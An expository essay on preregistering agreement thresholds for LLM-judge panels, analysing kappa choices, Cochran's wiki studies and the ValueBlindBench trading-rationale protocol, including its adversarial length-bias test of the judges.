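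If the judge misses a threshold, the protocol is to revise the rubric and test again until the judge passes. Each attempt should use new cases, and the overall risk of error should be calculated across all attempts. If an inadequate judge has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

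## Fixing the rule before the scores are seen

An evaluator can pass an agreement threshold without better judges by repeatedly revising and retesting the rubric. Once the scores are known, it is easier to change the coefficient, weights, items, judges or level of aggregation, any of which can turn a failure into a pass. Preregistration prevents this by having the evaluator post the whole analysis plan, with a time stamp, before anyone knows which version would pass.

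### One set of scores, 32 results

Suppose judges A, B and C score 100 outputs for accuracy. Ten are refusals, and all three judges give those a 1.

| Scores from A, B, C | 5,5,5 | 4,4,4 | 3,3,3 | 5,4,4 | 4,5,5 | 5,5,4 | 4,4,3 | 4,4,5 | 1,1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 26 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The evaluator has a threshold of 0.60 in mind but has written nothing else down. Mean pairwise quadratic kappa for the 90 real answers is 0.58, so the panel just fails. But the evaluator could also have used unweighted kappa, linear kappa or AC1, kept the refusals in, or dropped one of the judges. Four coefficients, two sets of outputs and four panels give 32 possible results:

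| Outputs | Judges | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 answers | A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 90 answers | A, B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 90 answers | A, C | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90 answers | B, C | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| All 100 | A, B, C | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| All 100 | A, B | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| All 100 | A, C | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
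| All 100 | B, C | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Nineteen of the 32 reach 0.60, and each change can be reasonably defended. Judge C disagrees most with the others, and excluding C gives a quadratic kappa of 0.70. Refusals are real outputs, and including them gives a quadratic kappa of 0.89. Most scores are 4s and 5s, which is a standard reason to prefer AC1, which is just above 0.60.

If there are several dimensions, the evaluator can also pool them or average their kappas, and can compare either the estimate or its lower confidence limit with the threshold. Together, these choices make 128 combinations. An evaluator who keeps the kappa of 0.58 can still choose its label, since 0.58 is "moderate" on the Landis–Koch scale and "fair to good" on Fleiss's.

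Choices like these can also determine whether published data meet a threshold. *StatABench* (2026), a benchmark of statistical analysis by language models, sorted scores into bins before computing Fleiss kappa and repeated the calculation with five different numbers of bins. Kappa for structural coherency, one of its seven dimensions, ranged from 0.388 to 0.602. Four dimensions would have met a threshold of 0.60 with 10 bins, two with 14, and one with 8, 12 or 16. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated legal issues that a model had extracted from court judgments. Their kappa for legal language was 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, so it would have met a threshold of 0.70 only with quadratic weights.

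### Evidence from preregistration research

An evaluator can benefit from having 32 analyses to choose from without trying them all. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) explains this using what Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths. A researcher who runs only one analysis may still have chosen it because of what the data looked like. Running 20 tests at the 5% level when there is nothing to find gives a 64% chance of at least one positive result. But when a researcher chooses a test based on the data, nobody knows how many tests to correct for.

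A researcher can choose an analysis after seeing the scores and sincerely believe that they would have chosen it whatever the scores were, because hindsight bias makes results seem more predictable once they are known.

Nosek and colleagues cite Kaplan and Irvin, who found that the rate of positive results in a sample of clinical trials dropped sharply after researchers had to register their main outcomes. They also cite Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, who compared published papers with the registered plans and found that 70% of the papers in their sample left out at least one outcome variable. The missing outcomes were mostly those without an effect. But Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for preregistration is correlational and that experiments have not yet established that it makes findings more reproducible.

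Some evidence suggests that thresholds affect reliability coefficients too. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* found an unusual number of published alpha values at 0.70, a common minimum. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Researchers may have adjusted their questionnaires until they passed, or lower values may have gone unpublished, but the excess alone doesn't show which.

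An agreement gate is an analysis plan, so an evaluator can register one without predicting that the judges will agree. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates registering a prediction, which makes clear what a theory implies, from registering an analysis plan, which makes clear how the researcher produced the evidence.

Some decisions depend on the data, such as what to do if nearly every score is a 5. Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree that covers each case, or scrambling the data before looking at them. Scrambling suits agreement studies well because shuffling each judge's scores across the outputs hides the actual agreement but preserves each judge's distribution, so the evaluator can still see any skew.

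### What a complete rule fixes

*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three key features of preregistration: researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan in a public repository before seeing the outcomes, and report every planned analysis. For an agreement gate, the plan should be specific enough for two people working separately to compute the same number and reach the same decision.

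| Element | What the evaluator writes down |
|---|---|
| Items | Population, sampling method, sample size and treatment of refusals |
| Judges | Model versions, prompts, settings, number of runs and dates |
| Invalid scores | Number of retries and treatment of outputs that still lack a score |
| Coefficient | Formula, weights and method of combining pairs of judges |
| Threshold | The value, the reason for it and the rounding |
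| Uncertainty | Point estimate or lower bound, confidence level and resampling unit |
| Level | One test for the whole rubric or one for each dimension |
| Multiple tests | Correction, if several tests could each permit a claim |
| Consequences | The claims that each outcome permits or rules out |

Naming the model does not fully specify a judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) built 60 judges by varying the model, the level of prompt detail and the amount of reasoning, then had each one mark the same 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Although every judge also received the correct answer, all 60 agreed on only 429 of the 600.

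Invalid scores can decide a close case. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which a human and an LLM can each answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess":

| | LLM: met | LLM: unmet | LLM: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Kappa is 0.42 if the evaluator drops every output that either rater could not assess, 0.39 if "cannot assess" counts as "unmet", and 0.37 if "cannot assess" is its own category. Only the first value would pass a threshold of 0.40. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend publishing the share of abstentions, because a kappa of 0.7 means something different when 40% of the answers are missing than when 5% are.

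The sample has to be large enough for what the rule requires. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a registered pilot test that could pass only if all four labels appeared among 102 judgments. One label had a true rate below 1%. At 0.7%, it would be missing from about half of such samples, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

The evaluator needs to correct for multiple tests if each dimension can get its own ranking, because every test gives an inadequate panel another chance to pass, as repeated attempts do. The correction is unnecessary when a single claim requires every dimension to pass, since each extra test then makes passing harder.

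### Why a revised rubric needs new outputs

After a failure, the evaluator will usually study the outputs on which the judges disagreed and rewrite the rubric to settle those cases. Agreement on the same outputs is then likely to rise, even if the new wording is no clearer in general. A clause such as "an answer with the right event but the wrong year gets a 3" resolves the disagreements that prompted it but may not improve agreement on other outputs.

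Choosing among several wordings makes this worse. Suppose five wordings all have a true kappa of 0.55, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate will reach 0.60 about 58% of the time, but a retest of that wording on new outputs will do so only 16% of the time. If the judges score the same outputs with all five wordings, the estimates share some error, so the bias is smaller but still present.

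The evaluator can still use the old outputs to write the rubric and needs new ones only for the test. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, which a later section covers, Han and Kim (2026) edited their rubrics on 20% of the data and measured agreement on the rest. They split the data by article or conversation, so no source text appeared in both parts.

### A specimen rule

The rule below is for ranking six models on three dimensions of a five-level rubric with a panel of three judges. The threshold of 0.60 is a placeholder, and the evaluator would have to derive the actual value from how much harm a wrong ranking would do.

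1. **Items.** We will work through a randomly ordered list of prompts until we have 50 that all six models answer, which gives 300 outputs. A person who has seen no scores will identify refusals. We will report refusal rates separately, and our claims will cover only prompts that every model answers.
2. **Judges.** The judges are three named model versions from three companies. Each will score every output once per dimension, with the attached prompts and settings, within seven days of the first request.
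3. **Invalid scores.** If a reply contains no whole number from 1 to 5, we will repeat the request once. If the second reply is also invalid, we will drop that output from the dimension.
4. **Coefficient.** For each dimension, we will compute quadratic weighted kappa for the three pairs of judges and take the mean. We will not round it before comparing it with the threshold.
5. **Uncertainty.** We will draw 50 prompts with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each prompt's outputs and scores together, and recompute the mean kappa. The limits are the 1.67th and 98.33rd percentiles, which divide a 5% error rate among three dimensions. A draw with an undefined kappa counts as zero.
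6. **Pass.** A dimension passes if the lower limit is at least 0.60, every pair of judges has a kappa of at least 0.40, and the mean stays at 0.60 or above when we leave out any one model. We will then publish the ranking for that dimension.
7. **Fail.** A dimension fails if the upper limit is below 0.60. We will publish no ranking and will report the disagreement as a finding about the rubric or the judges.
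8. **Inconclusive.** Every other result is inconclusive, as is any dimension with an undefined kappa or more than six dropped outputs. We will publish no ranking and will report whatever coefficients we can compute.
9. **Other statistics.** Whatever the outcome, we will report exact agreement, unweighted and linear kappa, and each judge's mean score. None of these can change the decision.
10. **New attempts and deviations.** A revised rubric or a different panel needs a new registration and 50 new prompts. We will report every attempt and list every deviation with its date and the scores we had seen by then.

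The rule tests each dimension separately, so high agreement on one can't hide low agreement on another. If the 300 outputs were independent, a panel with a true kappa of 0.70 would have a lower limit of at least 0.60 about 80% of the time. The real chance is lower because answers to the same prompt are related. The evaluator should estimate it from a pilot before registering the sample size.

### The wiki study

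A registered rule works only if the evaluator follows it. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (July 2026), Cochran tested whether an AI agent could answer questions more cheaply from a reorganized version of a 709-page wiki. The new version added one-line summaries and a search tool so that the agent could find pages without loading a large index. Cochran ran 40 questions twice on each of four versions of the wiki, using three access methods, for a total of 960 runs.

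GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 2 on correctness, completeness, citations and lack of padding, without knowing which version had produced it. Cochran had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.5 points out of 8. The difference between the new and original versions was +0.01 points, with a 95% interval of −0.27 to +0.26, so the new version met that standard.

To check the judge, the plan also called for a person to grade at least 15% of the runs. If Cohen's kappa between that person and the judge was below 0.60, Cochran would revise the rubric or the judge and regrade every answer. He graded 144 runs himself, also without knowing the version.

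| Dimension | Weighted kappa | AC1 | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.83 | 85% |
| Completeness | 0.56 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Citations | 0.10 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Padding | 0.13 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Pooled | 0.23 | 0.60 | 68% |

Cochran kept the GPT-5 scores as his main result without revising the rubric or regrading the answers. He called the failed check a material limitation and listed his decision as a deviation from the plan. He also reported AC1 and repeated the quality comparison on parts of the data.

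His first reason for not regrading is that the low kappa came from the prevalence effect on correctness and completeness, and from unclear definitions on citations and padding. The prevalence effect is a plausible explanation for correctness, where the graders matched on 85% of the answers. But agreement on citations and padding is low on every measure in the table. The judge treated thoroughness as padding and required a citation to support the claim beside it, while Cochran was more lenient on both. If an unclear rubric caused the disagreement, that is a reason to revise it and regrade, as his own rule required.

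The second reason is that the judge didn't know which version it was grading, so regrading could not have changed the comparison on correctness and completeness. That is probably right as long as the definitions of those two dimensions stayed the same, but the overall result also depends on citations and padding, where agreement was worst. The new version gained about 0.19 points on those two and lost about 0.18 on correctness and completeness. Its answers cited fewer pages, and the judge found less padding in them, so new definitions could have changed the two versions' scores by different amounts even with a blind judge.

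The overall conclusion would probably have held. Without the gains on citations and padding, the loss would have been 0.18 points, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.33, still within the 0.5 margin. Cochran also graded the new version higher on those two dimensions, by about 0.27 points, even though he interpreted them differently from the judge. This is better evidence than his argument about blinding. The conclusion is weaker for correctness and completeness alone, where his grades are consistent with a loss of up to 0.58 points.

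Because the rule was registered, readers could see that the check had failed. Pooled AC1 was 0.60, so someone who chose the coefficient after seeing the scores could have kept the same threshold and reported a pass. But registration did not ensure that Cochran would carry out the consequence he had written down.

Cochran mistakenly uploaded an outdated draft of the plan to the Open Science Framework, a public registry that doesn't allow later changes to a registration. The draft called for 1,440 runs instead of the final plan's 960. He disclosed the mistake and deposited the final plan separately. Both versions have the same quality margin, judge and type of human check.

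### Rules that evaluators followed

Cochran did follow a different kind of rule two months earlier, in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compared a wiki with ordinary document retrieval on 13 questions. GPT-5.4 was the main judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the second. If their scores on a ten-level criterion ever differed by more than two points, he would average both judges' scores for that criterion. This happened on all four criteria. After averaging, the wiki's advantage in organizing its answers fell below the two points he had predicted, and he reported the prediction as only weakly supported.

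He applied the consequence as the rule required, but the rule was a poor test of agreement. The largest difference between two judges' scores can never shrink as they score more questions, so almost any pair will eventually trigger the rule. Averaging also doesn't fix a criterion on which the judges' scores are unrelated. When the judges scored whether answers were grounded in their sources, their rank correlation was 0.04, and Gemini gave nearly every answer close to 10.

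Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, kept to much stricter thresholds and gave up much more by doing so. They wanted to test whether a language model could predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be correct. First, the model's answers had to be consistent. In one campaign, repeated rankings had a median correlation of 0.400, against a required 0.90. In another, agreement between answers to identical requests sent a day apart was 0.78, against a required 0.99. Zhu and Zhang stopped both campaigns without testing their main question.

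They later checked whether a different metric or more sampling would have let the study meet its thresholds, and neither would have. A simulated design with 748,000 requests failed in all 500 trials. A pilot with about 2% of the requests, run before they registered the thresholds, would have shown that these were unreachable. The thresholds test a model's consistency with itself, but evaluators who use panels should also find out what agreement is achievable before they fix a threshold.

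Cochran could average two existing sets of scores immediately, but regrading 960 answers and repeating the human check would have taken a lot of work. That may partly explain why he followed one rule and not the other. Evaluators should choose consequences they can realistically carry out, and withholding a claim usually takes the least work.

### Objections to hard gates

A gate restricts only claims, so an evaluator can still analyze the scores in any way and publish the results as exploratory. This answers the objection that gates don't suit exploratory work, where an evaluator with a new task may not know which coefficient or threshold makes sense and a strict rule could suppress an unexpected finding. Nosek and colleagues also suggest splitting a large dataset, exploring one part and leaving the other unexamined until a registered test. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*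 adds that researchers can register their data preparation and analysis steps even when they have no hypothesis to test. For the first study with a new rubric, a pilot without a gate is often the better choice.

Critics can also object that a pass-or-fail rule discards information. A kappa of 0.59 is practically the same as 0.61, yet the two can lead to opposite decisions. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), two rounds of coding agreed on 90.0% of the decisions in a medication problem. This missed the required 95%, although kappa was 0.85. The study kept this measure and two others that missed their thresholds, and reported each measure's reliability alongside it.

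That approach preserves all the information, but a gate that only requires disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from making an unsupported claim. It is better to publish the coefficient and its interval in every case and use the gate only to decide whether to publish the ranking. A cutoff is unavoidable because the evaluator must either publish the ranking or withhold it.

A more serious problem is that evaluators can register a threshold low enough for their panel to pass. An evaluator who has run a pilot knows roughly what the panel will score. The rule should therefore include the reason for the threshold and the probability that an inadequate panel would pass. Outside review would help more. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the results exist, and the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever the outcome. *Big little lies*, a survey of ways to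 manipulate statistical results, describes registered reports as a response to preregistrations that were vague, quietly changed, or written after the fact.

A strict plan can commit an evaluator to a bad analysis. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that deviating from a plan can improve a study's statistics and that preregistration cannot guarantee rigor. An evaluator who discovers that the registered coefficient is unsuitable should say so, but should still report the registered result first, with the consequence the plan attached to it, and then give the alternative and the argument for it. In the wiki study, Cochran could have regraded the answers as planned, published both sets of scores and then argued that the first set was good enough.

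## A gate applied in full: ValueBlindBench

ValueBlindBench, also called ValueAlpha, is a protocol for deciding which claims about AI investment decisions an evaluator may publish before the returns are known. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026, *ValueAlpha*) chose a weighted kappa, two thresholds and the consequences of each result before scoring began. They reject computing unweighted Fleiss kappa on a five-level rubric and describing it with a Landis–Koch label.

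### The experiment

Four models acted as traders: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In each round, a model received 60 minutes of cryptocurrency prices, its portfolio and a set of constraints, such as a cap on leverage. It then made a few trades and wrote a rationale for them. Each model played 50 rounds in each of five market periods, producing 1,000 rationales in total. Chang and colleagues removed dates and anything that identified events, so that the models could not recall how prices moved next.

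ValueBlindBench added 100 adversarial rationales to test the judges. Fifty were long, confident and wrong. The other fifty were correct but terse. Each of these had at most 60 tokens (roughly words), cited at least three features of the market data and contained no hedging.

Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini then scored every rationale from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Claude scored each rationale three times and the other two judges scored it once each, which made five calls per rationale and 5,500 calls for all 1,100 rationales.

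### From 5,500 calls to one kappa

The calculation has four steps:

1. Average Claude's three scores for each rationale.
2. Round the result to a whole level from 1 to 5. This applies only to kappa, and the published averages keep their fractions.
3. Compute quadratic weighted kappa for each of the three pairs of judges.
4. Take the mean of the three kappas.

The kappa for a single dimension is computed from the judges' scores on that dimension. The overall kappa is computed after combining each judge's six scores into one aggregate score.

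Averaging Claude's runs before comparing it with the other judges avoids counting one model as three judges. Chang and colleagues allowed this only if Claude's scores were consistent across runs, meaning that at least 90% of their variance came from something other than differences between runs. The actual figure was 98.7%. They had no such figure for GPT-5.5 or Gemini, which scored each rationale only once.

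The rounding step is harder to defend for the overall kappa. The median panel score for the 1,000 ordinary rationales was 4.50, on the boundary between a 4 and a 5, and half of the scores lay between 4.33 and 4.61. If two judges' six scores average 4.33 and 4.67, rounding turns a gap of a third of a point into a full point, but if they average 4.67 and 5, it removes the gap. A judge who gives three 4s and three 5s averages exactly 4.5, which some software rounds to 4 and some to 5, and "nearest category" doesn't specify which to use. The formula for quadratic kappa based on means and variances works with fractions, so the rounding was unnecessary.

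Chang and colleagues publish the mean of the three pairwise kappas but not the pairwise values, so readers can't tell whether all three judges agreed about equally or one was an outlier. They also mention unweighted Fleiss kappa as an additional statistic but don't give its value, so their results don't show how much the choice of coefficient mattered.

### Three outcomes and six dimensions

The same thresholds apply to the overall kappa and to each dimension:

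| Mean kappa | Outcome | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or above | Publish | A headline ranking or a claim about the dimension |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | Methodology finding | The problem with the judges or the rubric, but no headline claim |
| Below 0.2 | Halt | No ranking, only an account of what went wrong |

The overall kappa was 0.7168, with a 95% interval of 0.7006 to 0.7330, so it passed easily. The dimensions varied far more:

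| Dimension | Outcome | Mean kappa | 95% interval (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint awareness | Methodology finding | 0.2022 | 0.179 to 0.226 |
| Information use | Publish | 0.6037 | 0.598 to 0.608 |
| Position sizing | Publish | 0.7626 | 0.747 to 0.777 |
| Uncertainty handling | Publish | 0.7905 | 0.762 to 0.820 |
| Risk alignment | Publish | 0.8834 | 0.873 to 0.895 |
| Action coherence | Publish | 0.9354 | 0.922 to 0.951 |

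The evaluator could have published rankings on all six dimensions if the gate had used only the overall kappa. Chang and colleagues compared each pair of models on each dimension, for a total of 36 comparisons, and 20 differences were significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Three of the 20 were on constraint awareness, and the gate for that dimension downgraded them to tentative.

Constraint awareness only just avoided the lowest category. The registered rule compares the point estimate with the threshold, and 0.2022 is above 0.2. A rule that used the interval's lower bound, 0.1792, would have led to a halt. Chang and colleagues disclose this but keep the registered verdict, because they had not registered the lower-bound rule. That was the right decision, though the evidence hardly favors one verdict over the other. If the sampling error is roughly normal, the published interval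 implies about a 43% chance (Hayes and Krippendorff's q) that the true kappa is below 0.2.

The intervals need some caution because Chang and colleagues resampled whole market periods, and there were only five. Resampling whole periods is sensible if rationales from the same period resemble one another, but the interval will be very narrow if kappa is similar in all five. The interval for information use is only 0.010 wide, whereas a standard approximation for three judges gives a width of about 0.06, assuming 1,000 independent rationales and roughly normal scores. For constraint awareness, the same approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.24, which still includes 0.2.

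### Whether the adversarial rationales entered kappa

The paper leaves it unclear whether the overall kappa includes the 100 adversarial rationales. Including them could have changed it a great deal, because their average score was about 1.5, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary ones, and a few very bad items can greatly inflate quadratic kappa.

Suppose they were, and the judges agreed perfectly about them. We can then work backward from 0.7168 to the kappa for the 1,000 ordinary rationales, which depends on how widely each judge's scores for those rationales were spread:

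| Standard deviation of each judge's ordinary scores | Kappa for the ordinary rationales |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 |

The ordinary rationales alone would miss the publication threshold of 0.4 if the standard deviation were below about 0.8. A standard deviation that low is quite plausible, since half of the panel's average scores were within a range of 0.28 points.

Chang and colleagues probably left the adversarial rationales out of the kappa calculation. They describe kappa as using one score per judge for each "cycle", a word they mostly reserve for ordinary trading rounds. But they also equate a cycle with a "trajectory", and their count of 1,100 trajectories includes the adversarial ones. The kappa of 0.20 for constraint awareness also suggests that the adversarial rationales were left out. If all the judges had given them very low scores on this dimension,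 a kappa that low would require the judges to disagree by more than a point on a typical ordinary rationale.

One sentence in the paper would have resolved this. The gate also requires kappa for the ordinary rationales alone, because the published ranking uses only those.

### One winner and three tied models

A panel can pass the agreement gate even if its ranking depends on one judge. Chang and colleagues therefore dropped each judge in turn, recalculated the ranking and measured its rank correlation with the original.

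| Judge dropped | Rank correlation with the full panel |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude | 0.2 |

Claude came first in every version, including the one without Claude as a judge. With four models and the same winner, a rank correlation of 0.2 is possible only if the other three reverse their order, so the models in second and fourth place swapped.

This reversal is a small change because the three models' averages were almost identical. GPT-5.5 and Qwen were 0.027 points apart, and Gemini was between them, 0.009 from GPT-5.5 and 0.018 from Qwen. Even perfect judges would probably need thousands of rationales per model to establish the order.

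The plan required a fourth judge from another company if the rank correlation fell below 0.9 when any one judge was dropped. With only four models, swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation to 0.8, so any change in the order triggers the rule. In the scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fourth judge, Qwen and Gemini differed by 0.04 points, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.09. This interval rules out a gap of more than about a tenth of a point, though a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove a tie. Chang and colleagues report the three models as tied and publish no order among them.

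Claude's first place is much better supported. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each ranked Claude above their own entry, so a preference for their own writing can't explain the result. Claude also came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the samples all came from the same five market periods, and a model that led in every period would come first in every sample.

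An evaluator with one judge would have reported different findings. Of the 36 comparisons, 20 were significant with the full panel, 27 with Claude alone, 23 with GPT-5.5 alone and 19 with Gemini alone. Nine of Claude's 27, five of GPT-5.5's 23 and seven of Gemini's 19 were not significant with the panel. The extra findings for Claude and GPT-5.5 may reflect how each judge interprets the rubric rather than greater sensitivity.

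The agreement gate did not detect the tie. An overall kappa of 0.7168 can come mostly from differences between good and bad rationales, or between Claude and the rest, in which case it is weak evidence about the other three models. Besides dropping judges, Chang and colleagues could have dropped Claude's rationales and recomputed kappa to see how much agreement remained.

### The penalty for terse rationales

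The judges passed the first adversarial test. Chang and colleagues had predicted that long, confident and wrong rationales would score in the bottom quarter, and they averaged 1.44, compared with 4.35 for ordinary ones.

ValueBlindBench defined three possible results in advance for the terse but correct rationales. An average within 0.3 points of the ordinary rationales would mean that the judges rewarded substance, an average more than 0.5 points lower would indicate a bias toward longer text, and anything between would be inconclusive. The average was 1.54, which is 2.81 points lower (interval 2.77 to 2.85) and so indicates a bias toward longer text. When the correct rationales were short and the wrong ones were long, the judges scored the correct ones only 0.10 points higher.

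Chang and colleagues suggest that the penalty begins abruptly at about 60 tokens, because length and score were almost uncorrelated among the ordinary rationales (r = −0.077). Their own data make this unlikely. These are the shares of ordinary rationales below 60 tokens:

| Model | Below 60 tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 211 of 250 (84.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 250 (2.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 250 |
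| Qwen3-235B | 0 of 250 |

Gemini may have lost some points for brevity, but it can't have lost close to 2.81 points on most of its answers. Losing that much on every rationale below 60 tokens would have lowered its average by more than two points, yet it finished within 0.02 points of both GPT-5.5 and Qwen, which almost never wrote such short rationales.

The content of the terse rationales is a more likely explanation. They contained no hedging, so the judges had little to reward on uncertainty handling. A short text that cites three market features may also leave out position sizes and constraints. Judges applying the rubric as written could then give low scores on several dimensions, even if the trade was correct. The adversarial texts may also have been much shorter than Gemini's. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for memo-like writing from a preference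 for complete coverage of the rubric or for a certain style of reasoning. An evaluator could test length alone by shortening ordinary rationales without removing any of their points.

Whatever the cause, the result changed what they were willing to publish. Each claim under the protocol receives a verdict on agreement, stability and the adversarial tests, followed by a permitted level of publication:

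| Claim | Agreement | Stability | Adversarial tests | Permitted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude ranks first | Publish | Stable | Construct-sensitive | Qualified |
| Qwen and Gemini have a strict order | Publish | Tied | Construct-sensitive | No claim |

"Construct-sensitive" means the scores partly reflect something other than the quality the evaluator wants to measure. Chang and colleagues therefore say that Claude leads on this rubric's mixture of substance and coverage, not that it is the best investor.

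This part of the protocol is less strict than the agreement gate. A claim may be published with a qualification if the result is "construct-sensitive", but not if it is "contaminated", and the protocol sets no numerical boundary between the two. Chang and colleagues give the verdict as "construct-sensitive", although they discuss the same 2.81-point penalty under the heading of construct contamination. An evaluator who wants the adversarial tests to be as binding as the kappa threshold should specify beforehand how large a penalty would block the claim.

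### Rewriting the weakest dimension

Chang and colleagues suspected that the judges disagreed on constraint awareness because the rubric was vague. "Considers constraints" can mean a passing mention of risk limits or a full calculation. In Cochran's first wiki study, judges similarly agreed most on the criterion with the most concrete definition and least on the most holistic one.

They rewrote the level descriptions for this dimension only. To earn a 5, a rationale now had to show the arithmetic for cash, position and leverage against the numerical limits. GPT-5.5 then rescored 120 of the rationales. The average fell by 0.42 points, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.51, and the standard deviation rose from 0.60 to 0.81. Qwen also replaced Claude at the top of the ranking on this dimension.

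The wording clearly affects the scores, which is a good reason not to publish the old ranking. But one judge can't show whether the new wording improves agreement between judges. Kappa would rise from 0.20 to about 0.56 if all the extra variance in GPT-5.5's scores reflected differences that every judge could see, and fall to about 0.11 if it were all noise. Both figures assume that the other judges' scores have the same spread as GPT-5.5's. Chang and colleagues say the question remains open until the full panel rescores the sample.

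Han and Kim had five judges score the same items with the original rubric, a clarified rubric and a control version containing a random clause. The control helps separate the effect of a clearer definition from the effect of adding text. They counted a change in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

### The same results under other thresholds

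Chang and colleagues kept the form of Krippendorff's rule but changed the thresholds to 0.4 and 0.2. These match two boundaries in the Landis and Koch scale, although Chang and colleagues reject that scale's labels as a way to interpret kappa. "Publish" corresponds to "moderate" agreement or better, "methodology finding" to "fair", and "halt" to "slight" or "poor".

ValueBlindBench defends its thresholds as "operational decision thresholds, not universal labels of agreement quality". It fixed them before scoring so that nobody could adjust them afterward. That is a reason to set thresholds in advance, but it doesn't explain the choice of 0.4 and 0.2, since 0.3 or 0.6 would have been equally operational.

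Here are the published kappas under Krippendorff's two customary values:

| Scores | Kappa | At least 0.40 | At least 0.667 | At least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.7168 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Action coherence | 0.9354 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Risk alignment | 0.8834 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Uncertainty handling | 0.7905 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Position sizing | 0.7626 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
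| Information use | 0.6037 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Constraint awareness | 0.2022 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Five of the six dimensions pass at 0.40, four at 0.667 and two at 0.80. By Krippendorff's standards, Claude's first place would be tentative and the claims about information use would have to be dropped. Requiring the lower end of each interval to reach the threshold would not change any result in the table. However, the interval for uncertainty handling extends above 0.80, so its failure at that threshold is better described as inconclusive.

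Krippendorff set these values for alpha, but the table applies them to weighted kappa. With squared distances and this many rationales, alpha would be about the same as weighted kappa if the judges had equal averages and somewhat lower if they did not. Using alpha would therefore be unlikely to turn any failure into a pass.

Chang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds of 0.5 for publication and 0.25 for a halt. The overall result still passed, but constraint awareness now triggered a halt. None of their kappas lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so raising the publication threshold to 0.5 could not have changed any decision to publish. A test at 0.667 would have been more informative.

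There is a better case for the 0.4 threshold than the one in ValueBlindBench. Averaging three judges raises a reliability of 0.4 to 0.667 if their errors are independent, and averaging over many rationales reduces the error further. If each model has 250 rationales whose quality has a standard deviation of one point, and the true difference between two models is 0.3 points, a single judge with a reliability of 0.24 would put them in the wrong order only 5% of the time, according to the formula in the section on thresholds. Reducing that risk to 1% requires a reliability of 0.48. A threshold of 0.4 is therefore reasonable for a claim about a fairly large difference between averages.

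This level of agreement is much too low for claims about individual rationales. Chang and colleagues hope that companies will use the protocol to select training examples and review investment memos, both of which involve acting on single texts. In the biopsy data, pathologists 5 and 6 had a quadratic kappa of 0.40, and few people would want either one's diagnosis to decide their treatment.

Using Krippendorff's thresholds would still have required judgment. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalization, five LLM judges had an ordinal alpha of 0.659, just below the 0.667 threshold. Recalculating it with different software gave 0.668, just above the threshold. Adding the Gemini judges made a panel of seven, with an alpha of 0.535 in the first calculation and 0.579 in the second. Yet the five judges ordered the responses very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 between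 pairs. A ranking might have been usable even though alpha narrowly missed the threshold in one calculation.

### One market and no human panel

All the trades involved cryptocurrency, with one-minute prices as the main input. Chang and colleagues call the extension to other assets the least supported generalization of their work. The models received no company accounts or regulatory filings and did not have to assess prospects over several years. Judges who agree on a rationale for a short-term Bitcoin trade may disagree about one for buying a company's shares.

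ValueBlindBench also had no panel of human experts. Experts can't see future returns either, but they could have shown whether professional investors consider the terse rationales adequate and whether the rubric rewards qualities that matter in practice. Chang and colleagues suggest putting a future expert panel through the same gates as the LLM judges.

ValueBlindBench lists as a limitation that two of the three judges were also contestants, but according to the published model lists, all three were. It recommends that future panels include at least one judge that is not a contestant. In this study, DeepSeek filled that role only for the comparison between Qwen and Gemini, so every judge that ranked Claude first was also a contestant.

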